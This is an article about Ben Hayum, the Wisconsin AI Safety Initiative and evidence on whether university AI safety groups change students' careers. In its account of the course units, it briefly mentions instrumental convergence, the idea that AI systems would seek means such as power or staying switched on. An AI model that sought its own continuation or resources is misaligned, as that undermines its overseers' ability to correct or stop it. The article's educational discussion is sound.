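# Ben Hayum and the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative: views on running university AI safety groups

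## What Ben Hayum has said about student AI safety groups

Ben Hayum founded the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative (WAISI), a student group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in spring 2023, while he was an undergraduate. The group teaches students about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and helps some of them move into work on reducing those risks. It says it hopes to be "an incubator for high-impact careers". Dozens of universities now have such a group, and organizers elsewhere have written a good deal about how to run one. Hayum's public comments on the subject are limited to a few sentences in a January 2024 television report and some asides in a 2023 forum post that was mainly about something else.

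### University AI safety groups and their growth

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because the systems act in ways their makers did not intend. A university AI safety group is a student organization that teaches about these risks and helps members move into work on reducing them. These groups mainly do field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people in a field, though some also do their own research. The reasoning behind these groups is that the field needs more people, universities have many capable students who have not yet settled on a career, and when the first groups started, most of those students, including many already studying AI, had never heard of AI safety.

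Students usually join a group through an introductory fellowship, an unpaid discussion course in which small cohorts meet weekly with a facilitator, typically for six to ten weeks. Many groups base theirs on AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading list that Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher then at OpenAI, first put together in January 2021. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability.) The 2022 version involved about two and a half hours of reading and exercises a week, plus a discussion of an hour and a half. It started with the basics of machine learning, then covered the argument that advanced AI could threaten human survival, research on preventing that, and careers. Participants did not need a background in computer science, though it helped.

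Current fellowships look much the same. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* page describes an eight-week reading group as the main way people join. The Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* reports that the Yale safety group's fall 2025 fellowship also ran for eight weeks and took 25 students from a much larger pool of applicants.

The number of student AI safety groups has risen quickly. In mid-2022 one organizer knew of about 16 that ran substantial AI safety activities. Most were chapters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. By November 2022 the same organizer counted about 30. Organizers put the number at about 70 in 2024, and by then many groups had split off from their original effective altruism chapters. These informal tallies may have defined a group differently,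 but nobody disputes that the number has grown.

WAISI therefore started early, but was not among the first. In March 2023, during the semester WAISI was founded, The Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard group, then about a year old, had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and a fellowship of roughly 50 other students.

Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities in July 2026. Their list of promising campuses without one includes Ohio State and Michigan State, which are large public universities like Wisconsin. Both have founded groups, and they think there are so few because a lot has to go right before anyone starts one. A student has to learn about AI safety without a group to teach it, find out that outside help exists, and have the initiative to go ahead. Chin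 and Rodskog add that founding a group is frightening, because the founder becomes "the AI safety person" on campus, and that it takes a lot of time from people who tend to be busy already.

They also cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on respondents' careers. This counts in the groups' favor, but the survey reached people who were already in the field, so it doesn't show what share of participants in a typical fellowship will enter it.

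### The PBS Wisconsin interview

Hayum's only known interview about the group aired in January 2024 on *Here & Now*, a PBS Wisconsin news program. In *Professors, students tackle generative AI at UW-Madison*, the student journalist Jane McCauley (2024) reported on ChatGPT and similar tools on the Madison campus. Most of the report was about two teachers: Yonatan Mintz, an engineering professor interested in the ethics of AI, and Nate Jung, who teaches writing. Hayum, then a senior, appeared towards the end.

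Hayum said WAISI began when "a group of us" concluded that AI was "a really big deal" and that they should get involved. McCauley credits Hayum alone with founding the club, and there is no reason to doubt that he led it, but Hayum uses the plural throughout his own account. In the 2023 forum post, he names two fellow organizers, Austin Witte and Akhil Polamarasetty.

Hayum said the founders wanted "a system of a student group" that could "help many students year after year into this really important field", educate people about the field and raise awareness of its problems. This statement is the closest Hayum has come in public to giving a theory of change, which is a group's account of how its activities are supposed to lead to its final goal. It combines several aims, but in practice work towards one does not always serve the others.

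The first aim is a lasting pipeline. Helping students "into" a field means that some of them end up working in it, and "year after year" means that the help continues after the founders graduate. Student groups constantly lose their leaders, so an organizer with this aim has to think about handing over to new ones almost from the start. Hayum was in his final year when he said this. At least two other students have directed WAISI since its founding: Jeremy Kintana, who now works at Kairos, an organization that supports AI safety groups, and William Anderson, who graduated in December 2025.

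Educating people about AI safety is a different goal from preparing them for careers in the field. If a student finishes a fellowship, understands the arguments well, and becomes an accountant, the group has met the first goal but not the second. Hayum called the people to be educated "folks", a word broad enough to include students who aren't considering an AI career, and perhaps people outside the university.

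Raising awareness reaches even further, to people who will never attend a meeting. Hayum did some of this by going on television, where he ended by advising viewers to "buckle up", be ready, and be aware of what is happening.

The aims can support one another, since publicity brings in applicants and a good course turns a few of them into researchers, but they also compete for organizers' time. An organizer who mainly wants a pipeline has reason to pick students carefully and spend many hours on each, while a large public talk would do more to raise awareness. Hayum did not say which aim mattered most to him. He mentioned the pipeline first and said the most about it, but this is weak evidence of his priorities because he was speaking off the cuff to a general audience and someone later edited the footage. WAISI's description of itself also leans toward careers, but it is the institution's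 text and does not establish what Hayum thought.

The written version of the report doesn't clearly separate Hayum's remarks about risks from the reporter's, but the transcript of McCauley's broadcast labels each speaker. Hayum called misinformation an obvious risk. He then described a more targeted form of it, speaking as an imagined manipulator who would pick "misinformation that particularly you are susceptible to given your preferences, your biases".

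Between those two remarks, McCauley introduces the second as an example of "potential bias or even personal targeting". Hayum was referring to the biases of the person being misled. Many viewers would have taken the reporter's phrase to mean bias in AI systems themselves, such as a hiring program that marks down women, which Hayum did not mention on air. It was also McCauley, rather than Hayum, who said that the club met to discuss using AI against problems "from climate change to global health". This summary may well be accurate, but it gives the benefits of AI more prominence than anything Hayum is on record as saying about the group.

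He also did not mention, in the footage that aired, any danger of AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. This may reflect the report's topic and editing rather than a choice to keep the message mild for television. The report was about classroom use of chatbots, the broadcast used only a handful of his sentences, and McCauley may have left out parts where he talked about larger dangers. His post from the year before shows that he was very concerned about such dangers.

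### Remarks on organizing in a 2023 forum post

Hayum published the post soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of AI risk. It argued that members of the public were building programs around GPT-4 that pursued goals on their own, and that AI companies and safety researchers were overlooking the danger. Hayum wrote it within three days of first seeing such programs, admitted that they had "freaked me out a little", and said he mainly wanted to start a conversation. He therefore made his remarks on student groups in passing and in a hurry, when he had been organizing for a few months at most.

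Thanking Witte and Polamarasetty for comments on a draft, Hayum wrote that organizing WAISI had been "incredibly fruitful" because it let him "spar ideas with others and see which strongest ones survive". This is the only benefit of running a group that he has described from experience, and it is a benefit to the organizer. In this account, the group is a place where people can test half-formed views about AI on friends before strangers see them.

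Readers then criticized the post in public as well, objecting that Hayum might be misleading people about how intelligent and dangerous the programs already were. He added a long clarification at the top, saying that he did not expect the programs to set off a runaway growth in intelligence, but that he thought nobody could guarantee they were harmless. This was a useful early correction for someone who would be explaining AI risk to beginners, though Hayum drew no lesson from it for student groups.

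The developer of one of the programs had written about treating AGI with empathy, which Hayum thought badly confused because it mistook software for something like a person. He added that he did not mean to mock the developer. People come to their beliefs through a chain of causes, he thought, and the way to make things better is "not to punish the individual but to improve the chain". When a reader suggested a kinder tone, Hayum replied that he had tried to be kind but had perhaps not gone far enough, and he edited the text.

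Hayum was writing about a programmer he had come across on Twitter and did not apply this point to fellowships, but it would be sensible advice for an organizer. A student who dismisses AI risk has usually heard a poor version of the argument, or none, and shaming that student in front of a cohort is unlikely to help. A course of good readings is one way to improve the chain.

Hayum was much less hopeful about changing public opinion. His post lists better public discussion of AGI as one of six possible responses to the danger. The idea was to explain the risks clearly and get people to stop treating AI as human, so that fewer of them would build dangerous programs. But he wrote that success did not seem "anywhere near likely", "given how difficult changing public opinion is", and that relying on people to be careful voluntarily was no long-term solution anyway. He kept the idea on the list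 as "still worth mentioning". He also wondered whether showing influential people clear examples of dangerous behavior would worry them enough to act, but left the question open.

Hayum's doubt in 2023 is in slight tension with the interview, in which raising awareness is one of the group's purposes. The two are compatible, because he doubted whether persuasion could restrain everyone with the skill to build a risky program, and a campus group can do some good by informing a few hundred people. He may also have changed his mind in the months between. He has not explained how the two views fit together, and he has published nothing else on the question.

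### Questions on which Hayum's view is unknown

The interview and the post are Hayum's only known public statements about running a student group. He seems to have written no retrospective on what his group did and what worked or failed, although he may have commented on forums or given unrecorded talks. His influence on WAISI went further than his published words. Anderson, the later director, thanks Hayum, Kintana and others at WAISI on a personal website for their "wisdom, guidance, and friendship", but does not say what the guidance consisted of.

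Hayum has taken no public position on most of the questions organizers argue about. These include how long an introductory fellowship should last, what students should read in it, how selective a group should be, and whether talent or motivation should count for more in choosing applicants. They also include where to recruit, how to attract graduate students and professors, how close to stay to effective altruism groups, and whether advertising should mention catastrophic risk openly, which organizers elsewhere voted on in 2024. Hayum has not said how he prepared the handover to later leaders, how many of WAISI's early members he expected to go into AI safety, or whether he thinks the group has worked.

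## How the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative was set up and what it has done

The Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative (WAISI) has a statement of purpose that is more specific than anything Hayum has said in public. WAISI says on the Effective Altruism Forum that it wants to incubate careers "promoting and facilitating the safe advancement of artificial intelligence". It also promises students resources for gaining technical skills.

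A business incubator supports young companies until they can survive alone. A student group that takes the comparison seriously has to keep helping people after a course ends, with research projects, introductions and job advice, and to judge itself by what members go on to do. The phrase "high-impact" also implies that some jobs do far more good than others and that the group can tell which. The statement does not name those jobs or set a target for how many students should end up in them.

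### The two tracks of 2023

The fullest description of WAISI's early teaching is *Foundational concepts to understand AI*, a November 2023 web page from UW–Madison's biochemistry department. It describes local WAISI programs on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and governance (the laws, standards and agreements that control how people build and use AI). The local classes had closed by then, so the page directed readers to two free online courses linked from WAISI's website.

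WAISI did not write those courses, whose session titles match the units of BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* and *AI Governance (2023)*. BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that trains people for careers it considers high-impact, and Richard Ngo originally designed its alignment course. Many other groups used much the same material.

WAISI's local classes probably drew on these courses too, but the available records don't confirm this or show whether the classes followed the same order. "Closed" may have meant that enrollment had ended for the term or that WAISI had stopped offering the classes. McCauley reported that members met throughout the semester. The records also don't show how students applied, how large the first cohorts were or who led them.

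### The alignment course

The online alignment course had ten units. It began with machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The next unit introduced artificial general intelligence and the argument that larger neural networks become predictably more capable.

Two units then covered ways that training can go wrong. One covered reward misspecification, in which developers reward a system for something other than what they want. The university's page gives the example of language models that state false facts. Training them on human feedback makes this rarer but also makes the remaining falsehoods harder to spot. The same unit covered instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money, computing power or staying switched on.

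Goal misgeneralization is a separate problem that can arise even when the reward is right. The system learns a goal that happens to earn the reward during training, then pursues that goal in new situations where it produces a different result. For example, a program trained on video game levels where a coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to run right, and keep doing so when the coin is moved.

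The course then turned to possible remedies, including scalable oversight, which lets people supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated for one person to evaluate. BlueDot Impact's *Task decomposition for scalable oversight* includes almost two hours of reading on one family of methods, which break a hard task into parts that are easier to check and then combine the answers. Iterated amplification repeats this process to train increasingly powerful systems. One of the readings applies the approach to summarizing books. Students are also expected to learn the method's assumptions and limitations.

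A second unit on oversight covered adversarial techniques, such as training one model to point out another's mistakes. These models cannot always explain how they detected a mistake, which limits how far a human supervisor can rely on them. The next topic was interpretability, which examines a network's internal connections to work out how it reaches its answers.

The last three units were broader. One introduced governance, on the grounds that a technical solution would not be enough. Another covered agent foundations, a theoretical field that studies where standard ideas about machine learning fail for agents acting in the real world. The final unit, on careers and projects, included a warning that AI safety was a young field with few obvious openings, and a request that participants set aside time to think about their goals. WAISI itself would have had to provide most of the help expected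 of an incubator, since only one unit dealt with careers.

### The governance course

The governance course also started with the basics of machine learning, then introduced catastrophic risks from misuse, conflict and accidents. It shared some materials with the alignment course, including a video on how ChatGPT works. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023) lists 60 to 100 minutes of readings for each week. One article in the second week was about AI agents such as Auto-GPT, the kind of program that had alarmed Hayum that spring.

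The third week covered why AI could remain dangerous even if most developers behaved responsibly. The next three weeks covered the case for regulation, step by step. Governments could set safety standards for large-scale AI development, but developers in countries without such rules could still cause damage worldwide. One response is non-proliferation, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. The readings on this focused on advanced chips and computing power. The other response is to bring more countries into international agreements.

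Countries will hesitate to sign an agreement if they cannot tell whether others are keeping to it. In one reading, Yonadav Shavit considered how inspectors could monitor computing hardware to check compliance with rules on training large models. BlueDot Impact (2023) also mentions treaties with verification methods that protect privacy.

The seventh week surveyed other proposals, including better governance inside AI companies, slowing AI development, and a "CERN for AI", an international project modeled on the European physics laboratory. The course ended with career advice and a project, for which participants chose one of four tracks. Reynolds chose the field-building track, which covers the kind of work that student groups do.

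BlueDot Impact replaced the alignment course in 2024 and now advises newcomers to take the later version. A group that used the 2023 readings would have needed to update its teaching within about a year.

### Later leaders and programs

Jeremy Kintana's dates as director are not documented. William Anderson held the post by May 2025, when UW–Madison's *Anderson, William* described him as a rising junior who had just finished his second year. He graduated only seven months later. Robey reported in *Researchers, policymakers gather to decode the future of AI* that by February 2026 WAISI had co-presidents, including Anaya Mandal, a computer science major.

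The group has continued without Hayum, its founder, as he hoped it would, and has changed leaders at least twice. No public account explains how it chooses them. These later leaders and their members carried out WAISI's work from 2025 onwards, and no known record connects Hayum to it.

According to Anderson, WAISI was still running separate introductory programs in technical AI safety and policy in early 2026, for about 50 students a semester. At the usual cohort size, that would mean six to eight discussion groups at a time. Anderson also counts more than 130 members, over 80 of them in advanced reading groups. Those groups include people from at least 12 machine learning labs on campus. Anderson does not define membership or say how many students finish a course. WAISI has become a tax-exempt nonprofit and has hosted speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR, an organization that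 tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

UW–Madison's *Sakman, Viktoria* lists Viktoria Sakman as a cohort leader for "AI Safety Technical Fundamentals" in 2025. She taught topics including reward specification, interpretability and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. The 2023 online course also includes the first two topics but has no unit on adversarial attacks. WAISI seems to have kept some of the older material and either added to it or moved to a newer curriculum.

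### Congress, businesses and the 2026 symposium

In February 2025, WAISI students demonstrated AI risks to congressional staff at an exhibition in Washington. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for laws against catastrophic AI risks, hosted the event. The center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) reports that groups from 14 universities took part and that Representative Bill Foster of Illinois and many staffers attended.

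That announcement does not name WAISI, but UW–Madison's *Present Harms and Future Risks* (2025) describes what the Wisconsin students showed. One demonstration used voice models that mimic emotional speech, which someone could use to flood emergency lines with fake calls or to mislead a member of Congress with calls from invented constituents. WAISI also demonstrated how AI agents built into a company's workflow can create new security weaknesses when they interact, a topic close to Anderson's research on the security of multi-agent systems.

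The Center for AI Policy hoped the exhibition would help persuade Congress to pass AI legislation. It is unknown whether the exhibition changed any staffer's mind. The center has since run out of funding and stopped most of its work, though it still trains young advocates.

Anderson and Sakman presented the demonstrations again on May 29, 2025, at a conference for IT professionals in Madison. Their half-hour session was also meant to cover present harms, reasons to expect rapid progress to continue, efforts to reduce the risks, and ways to get involved.

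Anderson made a more commercial case for safety that October, at a Wisconsin Technology Council lunch. He compared AI safety to seat belts and brakes, according to In Business Madison's *Keeping a close eye on AI*. He argued that people use cars because they trust them, and that businesses will not get the full benefits of AI if their systems keep failing. He advised companies to treat AI agents as "an untrusted insider" and to consider the most harm an agent could do with each tool they gave it. He also hoped that within five years Madison would join Boston, Berkeley, Washington and London as a center for the field.

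The 2023 courses covered catastrophe near the start, whereas Anderson's published remarks to this business audience focused more on trust and economic benefits. He did tell them that nobody fundamentally understands how AI systems work or what goals they have.

WAISI's largest known event was the AI Meets Society Symposium on February 21, 2026, co-hosted with the university's School of Computer, Data & Information Sciences. According to UW–Madison's *AI Meets Society (AIMS) Symposium*, the morning session covered AI's current uses and the afternoon session covered where it was going, each with short talks, a panel and workshops. The speakers included computer scientists, a historian, the head of Wisconsin's workforce department and policy researchers. Two state legislators, one from each party, sat on both a panel and the advisory board. One of them, the Republican Adam Neylon, had appeared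 with Anderson at the October lunch.

The organizers advertised room for 300 people, and Anderson's website lists a planned size of 320. Robey, who wrote for the school that co-hosted the symposium, reports that over 150 attended but does not say how many were students. Attendance was about half the advertised capacity, but still large for a student group's all-day Saturday event. Admission favored graduate students over undergraduates, and the workshops assumed no prior expertise, so the event probably did more for WAISI's connections and public reach than for training its own members.

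### Former leaders and Kairos

At least two former directors have gone on to work in or around AI safety. After graduating, Anderson became a fellow at MATS, a program that pairs newer AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Kintana works at Kairos, whose Pathfinder program gives student organizers mentorship, funding and other resources. Anderson also mentors organizers through Pathfinder.

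Kintana also advises the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Chin and Rodskog launched in July 2026 with funding from Kairos. It uses online searches and personal referrals to find students who could start groups at universities without one. It then holds a short call with candidates to check how well they understand AI safety, whether they share the project's aims, and whether they have enough initiative and free time. Promising students then get help finding co-founders, building a website and planning their first activities until they are ready to apply to Pathfinder. The project has focused on the United States so far, but Chin expects it to expand abroad.

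Chin and Rodskog name WAISI as an example of a strong group outside the most elite universities. They know the field well, but their assessment is not independent because of Kintana's role in their project.

If former WAISI leaders help start many successful groups, their influence could spread well beyond Wisconsin. But new groups reduce AI risk only if some of their members eventually do useful work on the problem, and it is too early to know whether members of the groups that Kintana and Anderson are helping will do so.

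It is also hard to tell how much WAISI changed its own leaders' careers. Anderson worked with two research groups at Wisconsin, completed a technical AI safety curriculum in 2024 and held a summer research fellowship in Chicago. Any of these might have led him to MATS without a student group, or WAISI might have encouraged him to pursue them. Directors are also likely to be among a group's most committed members, so their careers are a poor guide to what happens to the 50 or so students who take an introductory course each semester. To find that out, WAISI would have to follow up with those students and compare them with similar applicants who did not take part. No such figures from WAISI are publicly known.

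## What other groups reported about their own results

Organizers at several other universities have published retrospectives with figures on their participants. The fullest recent ones come from the AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech, whose organizers have written up two academic years in a row. Readers can use these retrospectives to check Hayum's hopes that a student group can help people year after year and that educating students about AI safety brings some of them into the field.

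### From applicants to engaged members

In 2024–25 the Georgia Tech group offered a six-week introductory fellowship, a shortened version of BlueDot Impact's course. Over 160 people applied, and the group ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students. Yixiong and Parv estimated in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that over 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members had come through the fellowship, but that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members.

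Sixteen cohorts of that size make 96 to 128 fellows. At most a fifth of them, about 19 to 26 people, became engaged members that year, and the rest went no further with the group. That isn't necessarily a poor result for the time spent. The cohorts met for 90 minutes a week, for a total of 144 hours of discussion. If conversion was close to 20%, facilitators spent about 5.5 to 7.5 hours in discussions for each engaged member, plus preparation.

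Yixiong and Parv use machine learning terms to describe the course as "high recall and low precision", meaning that it catches nearly everyone who will become active, along with many people who won't. The 90% figure is weak evidence that the fellowship changes minds, though. The fellowship is the normal way into the group, so almost every engaged member would have passed through it regardless.

The following year was much bigger. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, gives figures that add up to 359 applications for a technical course and a policy course. The group took about 169 people, but only 70 were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students and people from outside the university. By the end, the technical cohorts had shrunk to about half their starting size and the policy cohorts to 85%, leaving roughly 100 people. Some of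 those who left had stopped doing the readings first.

The first large groups had similar losses. In the fall of 2022, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment attracted over 230 applicants to a joint fellowship and enrolled about 130 in 13 reading groups. About 60 were attending when the organizers wrote their report, before the course had ended. The two groups had advantages that few have had since. Over a dozen organizers each gave more than ten hours a week, and the Harvard group had its own office for meetings. All but one of the reading group facilitators had done research on the topic they were teaching, so weak teaching is unlikely to explain most of the dropout.

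MIT lost noticeably more people than Harvard, which the organizers suspected was due to the late start there, the lack of an office, fewer groups of friends joining together, and perhaps a dislike of reading groups among MIT students. They also thought they had put the material in the wrong order. Many fellows liked the recent interpretability research best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left.

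Policy courses seem to retain participants better, though results vary. Harvard and MIT's governance fellowships kept 14 of their 15 participants, but one reader of their report suspected that most of them were already keen on the subject. A policy group at George Washington University did worse with a more demanding format. In spring 2026, it asked 12 fellows to attend eight workshops and write a think-tank-style policy memo, and five finished. In *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, the founder reports being "underwhelmed" and says they would run a reading group instead. Around 50 students came to at least one of the group's events that semester, and about a dozen came regularly.

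### From interest to a career

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reported the strongest results for members going on to work in AI safety. In 2025–26, more than 15 of its members took paid fellowships or full-time jobs in the field, at places including METR, Anthropic and MATS. Its organizers call it an "outlier year".

The organizers attribute the improvement to picking out promising students during the fellowship and giving them experienced organizers' time. They recommend these students for research projects, send them to workshops, and tell them they would make good organizers. Most of this happens in one-to-one conversations, which the organizers think other groups neglect. The group's leaders have about four a week with newcomers. Yixiong had dinner with Parv one Tuesday and recruited him as an organizer within about a week. Parv went on to the Astra Fellowship, an AI safety program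 in Berkeley, and is now chief of staff at METR.

The 15 placements and the 169 fellows cover different sets of people, so dividing 15 by 169 does not give a 9% success rate. Parv, for example, was already helping to lead the group in 2024–25. Many of the placements are temporary fellowships, which train people for the field but don't guarantee them a job in it.

The group was much less successful with programs that offered the same help to everyone. It set up study groups around ARENA, a demanding course in the programming skills that alignment researchers need. These looked promising in 2025, when they had eight members, most of whom planned to become full-time safety researchers. A year later, about 40 people had taken part, and two of them still worked with the group. It has since replaced the study groups with workshops lasting two or three hours. Organizers also mentored six research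 projects and expect two of them to produce something publishable, both behind schedule. When they offered to help fellows design projects and approach outside mentors, nobody continued with a project afterwards. The organizers are not sure this is worth fixing, since people who need that much pushing may not be suited to the work.

The University of British Columbia group is a better test of what education does by itself, because its founders expected education to achieve a lot. Lucy and Josh describe in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* how they started the group in their final year, with the modest aim of getting one to three students excited about AI safety. Their events averaged over 30 people, about 50 took part in their programs, and more than 150 joined the group's online chat. But Josh had also hoped that students thought so little about choosing careers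 that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect many of them.

He measured this with an anonymous survey at the first and last sessions of the technical course. Participants rated, from one to five, how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 to 3.69, and the median stayed at 3.5.

Even that small rise may only reflect who answered, because 22 people responded the first time and only 16 the second. If those 16 were all among the original 22, and the other six had started at an average of about 2.7, the group average would have risen to 3.69 without anyone changing their answer. This is quite plausible, since students who care less about a subject are the most likely to stop attending. Josh's impression as a facilitator was that people were not changing their plans.

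He suggests several reasons. AI safety jobs are scarce and competitive, Vancouver has no significant organization in the field, and some students have families or finances that rule out an uncertain career. He also thinks people usually need months or years to absorb the arguments, and few will ever rearrange their lives around an idea. The group twice invited participants to try a short project. Nobody completed one the first time, and the second time, in the week before final exams, two people turned up.

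Still, Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and they guess that the group played some part in at least a few of those career decisions. One of their original goals was to have four or more people working in the field within two years "because of the group's existence". They may have met it, since the number is high enough, but nobody has established that four of those people work in the field because of the group.

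Some of the Vancouver group's trouble came from disagreement over its purpose. The founders cared most about extinction and other catastrophes, but they defined AI safety broadly enough to include bias, misinformation and deepfakes, hoping to welcome everyone. Most attendees were mainly interested in those present-day harms and wanted to discuss them more, which led to what Lucy and Josh call a "tug-of-war". They advise founders who want to focus on catastrophic risks to start small, establish that focus, and then expand.

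The founder of the George Washington group learned much the same thing. That group deliberately required no particular view of AI, and most of its members' memos dealt with topics the founder considered "mundane", such as deepfakes and mental health chatbots. The Harvard and MIT groups had a different problem because they advertised alignment as an interesting technical puzzle. One of their organizers noted that many applicants to their research program were excited about AI but not much concerned about safety.

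On this evidence, Hayum can realistically hope to bring a small number of students into the field, and a course alone is seldom enough to do it. The Georgia Tech organizers say that almost all of their members who won competitive fellowships, or who seem likely to stay in AI safety, showed interest early. They give this as a reason to concentrate on such people. It also suggests that the group's own fellowship mostly identifies students who were already likely to become safety researchers, and only occasionally leads others into the field.

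### Keeping a group going

Hayum also hoped the group would last, but finding such people makes that harder because the members most committed to AI safety are the most likely to leave to work on it. During her second semester as co-leader, Lucy was at a fellowship in London, and others in Vancouver had to take over her work.

Students founded a technical AI safety group at Oxford in January 2022, as part of an existing student society for AI. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* reports that 65 people signed up for the group's course and between 24 and 73 attended each of its nine talks. The founders said they wanted to get more and better technical people into safety research. They soon had second thoughts about this objective and added a note that they no longer endorsed everything in the report.

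A student who later ran the group for a year said that objective had led it to gather clever technical students who found research more interesting and prestigious than organizing. When the group needed a new leader, hardly anyone was suited to the job or wanted it. This student was already busy and stressed, disliked logistics, and took over mainly because it seemed nobody else would.

That year, the new leader kept to the previous plan without examining it much, tried to serve philosophers, economists and engineers at once, and felt constantly behind. Other members happily ran projects they cared about, some of them extremely well, but the leader was reluctant to hand out dull tasks to friends and ended up handling the posters, room bookings and emails. The talks took a lot of effort, and the most committed members would have been just as happy with only the social events that followed.

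The former leader thinks the group should have planned for succession from its first day by recruiting some people who enjoy organizing, and should have cut its activities to those the members wanted to run. The next handover went very well, which the former leader attributes to luck. In the summer of 2024 the team left the AI society and became an independent organization, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). It now has a programme manager who handles operations and community building, the kind of work no one at Oxford had wanted to do.

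Lucy and Josh found succession hard, even though they knew from the start that they had only one year. Only one participant from their first-term course wanted to lead a discussion group in the second term. They recommend approaching the most engaged members individually and having everyone on the team write down how to do their job before the year ends. The founder of the George Washington group had even less time, having started it in their final semester, and graduated along with two other main organizers. A successor is in place, but the founder admits that starting the group will probably not have been worth the time if it shuts down soon.

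Georgia Tech's group has made the most systematic attempt to avoid these problems. Each semester its organizers invite promising graduates of the fellowship to join them. New recruits do a two-week trial of practical work, which shows who is reliable, and then meet regularly with an experienced organizer. Yixiong and Parv urge groups to keep written guides and lists of contacts, because a group may well do more good after its current leaders leave than while they are there. Georgia Tech's group reported in April 2026 that its founder, Gaurav Sett, had moved on to a doctorate elsewhere and that over 70 students were taking the fellowship each semester, four years after Sett started it.

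Harvard's group, since renamed AISST, has also lasted. It reported that its members released more than 24 papers and policy works in the summer of 2024. Together with WAISI's own changes of leadership, these cases show that a student group can outlive its founders, but not how often that happens, since a group that collapses after a year rarely has anyone left to write about it.

### Whether a group caused a career

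The same bias affects everything else in these retrospectives. Organizers decide whether to publish, and a good year makes a more attractive post. They are also judging their own work, often while they depend on grants or are looking for jobs in the field. The George Washington founder ended the post by inviting AI safety employers to get in touch. Still, the founder was unusually candid in pointing out that the members who answered the exit survey, and rated the group 8.7 out of 10, were the ones who had liked it enough to stay.

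Even impartial organizers would face the harder problem of not knowing for sure what strong students would have done without their group, as with Anderson's route to MATS. The George Washington founder feels "pretty confident" that at least three members are now heading for careers in AI safety or policy that they would not otherwise have pursued, but acknowledges that some would have done great things anyway. The early Oxford report has slightly firmer evidence. At least two people on a selective machine learning course run by Redwood Research, a safety research organization, had never heard of AI safety before they came to the group's events a few months earlier, though they might have heard of it somewhere else the following year.

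Individual success stories leave it unclear how much the groups helped. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student in computer science at Georgia Tech, credits the fellowship with helping him apply to MATS, and the group's organizers list him among their successes. He was already a researcher, but the group may well have changed what he works on. Lucy mentioned AI timelines to someone at a dance class who already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the Vancouver group's events and later got into MATS and a fellowship at Anthropic, but it seems very unlikely that the events were the main reason.

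The best-known numbers in favor of student groups come from the 2023 survey that Chin and Rodskog cite. Asya, who works at Coefficient Giving, the funder that ran the survey, describes it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The funder asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers, and 82 of them (25%) named a university group. That is impressive for an unprompted answer, and it is some evidence that the groups affected people's careers, because people have some idea of what changed their minds.

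But Coefficient Giving found its respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do this sort of field-building, and Asya warns that the answers may be skewed. It also funds many university groups. Very few AI safety groups existed before 2022, so many of the 82 were probably thinking of effective altruism groups, which several of Asya's interviewees mention by name.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside evaluation of a comparable program, surveyed and tracked people who had attended the short program for newcomers to AI safety research. It concluded that 5–10% of them plausibly became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. At that rate, between 5 and 13 of Georgia Tech's 96 to 128 fellows of 2024–25 would eventually do the same. The true figure is probably lower, since a weekly discussion course requires less work and attracts more people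 who are only curious.

In *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), staff at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, modeled a well-funded group at a top university. They measured benefits in years of research, adjusted for the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. They estimated that a group with a budget of $350,000 would add about 50 of these years compared with having no group. That is 140 per million dollars, close to the 170 they estimated for paying an experienced scientist directly.

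It is right to compare having a group with having none, but the staff had to guess what students would do in each case, and they describe their assumptions as first-pass guesses. The model assumes that groups change careers, so it can't be used as evidence that they do. It also describes a kind of group that few universities have. The George Washington group, for example, spent a few thousand dollars in its first semester.

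Longer follow-up would help settle the matter, because most retrospectives cover only one year. An organizer at the University of Chicago, replying to Yixiong and Parv, estimated that a beginner needs at least three years to reach an organization that does good research. Georgia Tech may already have a comparison group for its members. In the fall of 2025 it accepted about 80 of 244 applicants, and its organizers believe they turned away several excellent ones for lack of room. They also call their selection "noisy", which means luck decided some close cases. If they kept in touch with the applicants they narrowly accepted and those they narrowly rejected, they could see in a few years whether the two groups' careers had diverged.

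## Where organizers agree and disagree

In 2024, organizers tried to work out which lessons their groups had in common. In June, 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities discussed how student groups could best reduce AI risk. Seven groups then separately wrote retrospectives of about two pages each, so that they wouldn't copy one another's opinions. In August, about 15 organizers at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups, voted on 21 claims based on those documents and then discussed eight of them, mostly the controversial ones. Organizers from 13 groups took part in at least one stage. Hayum is not known to have taken part, and nobody seems to have held a newer vote.

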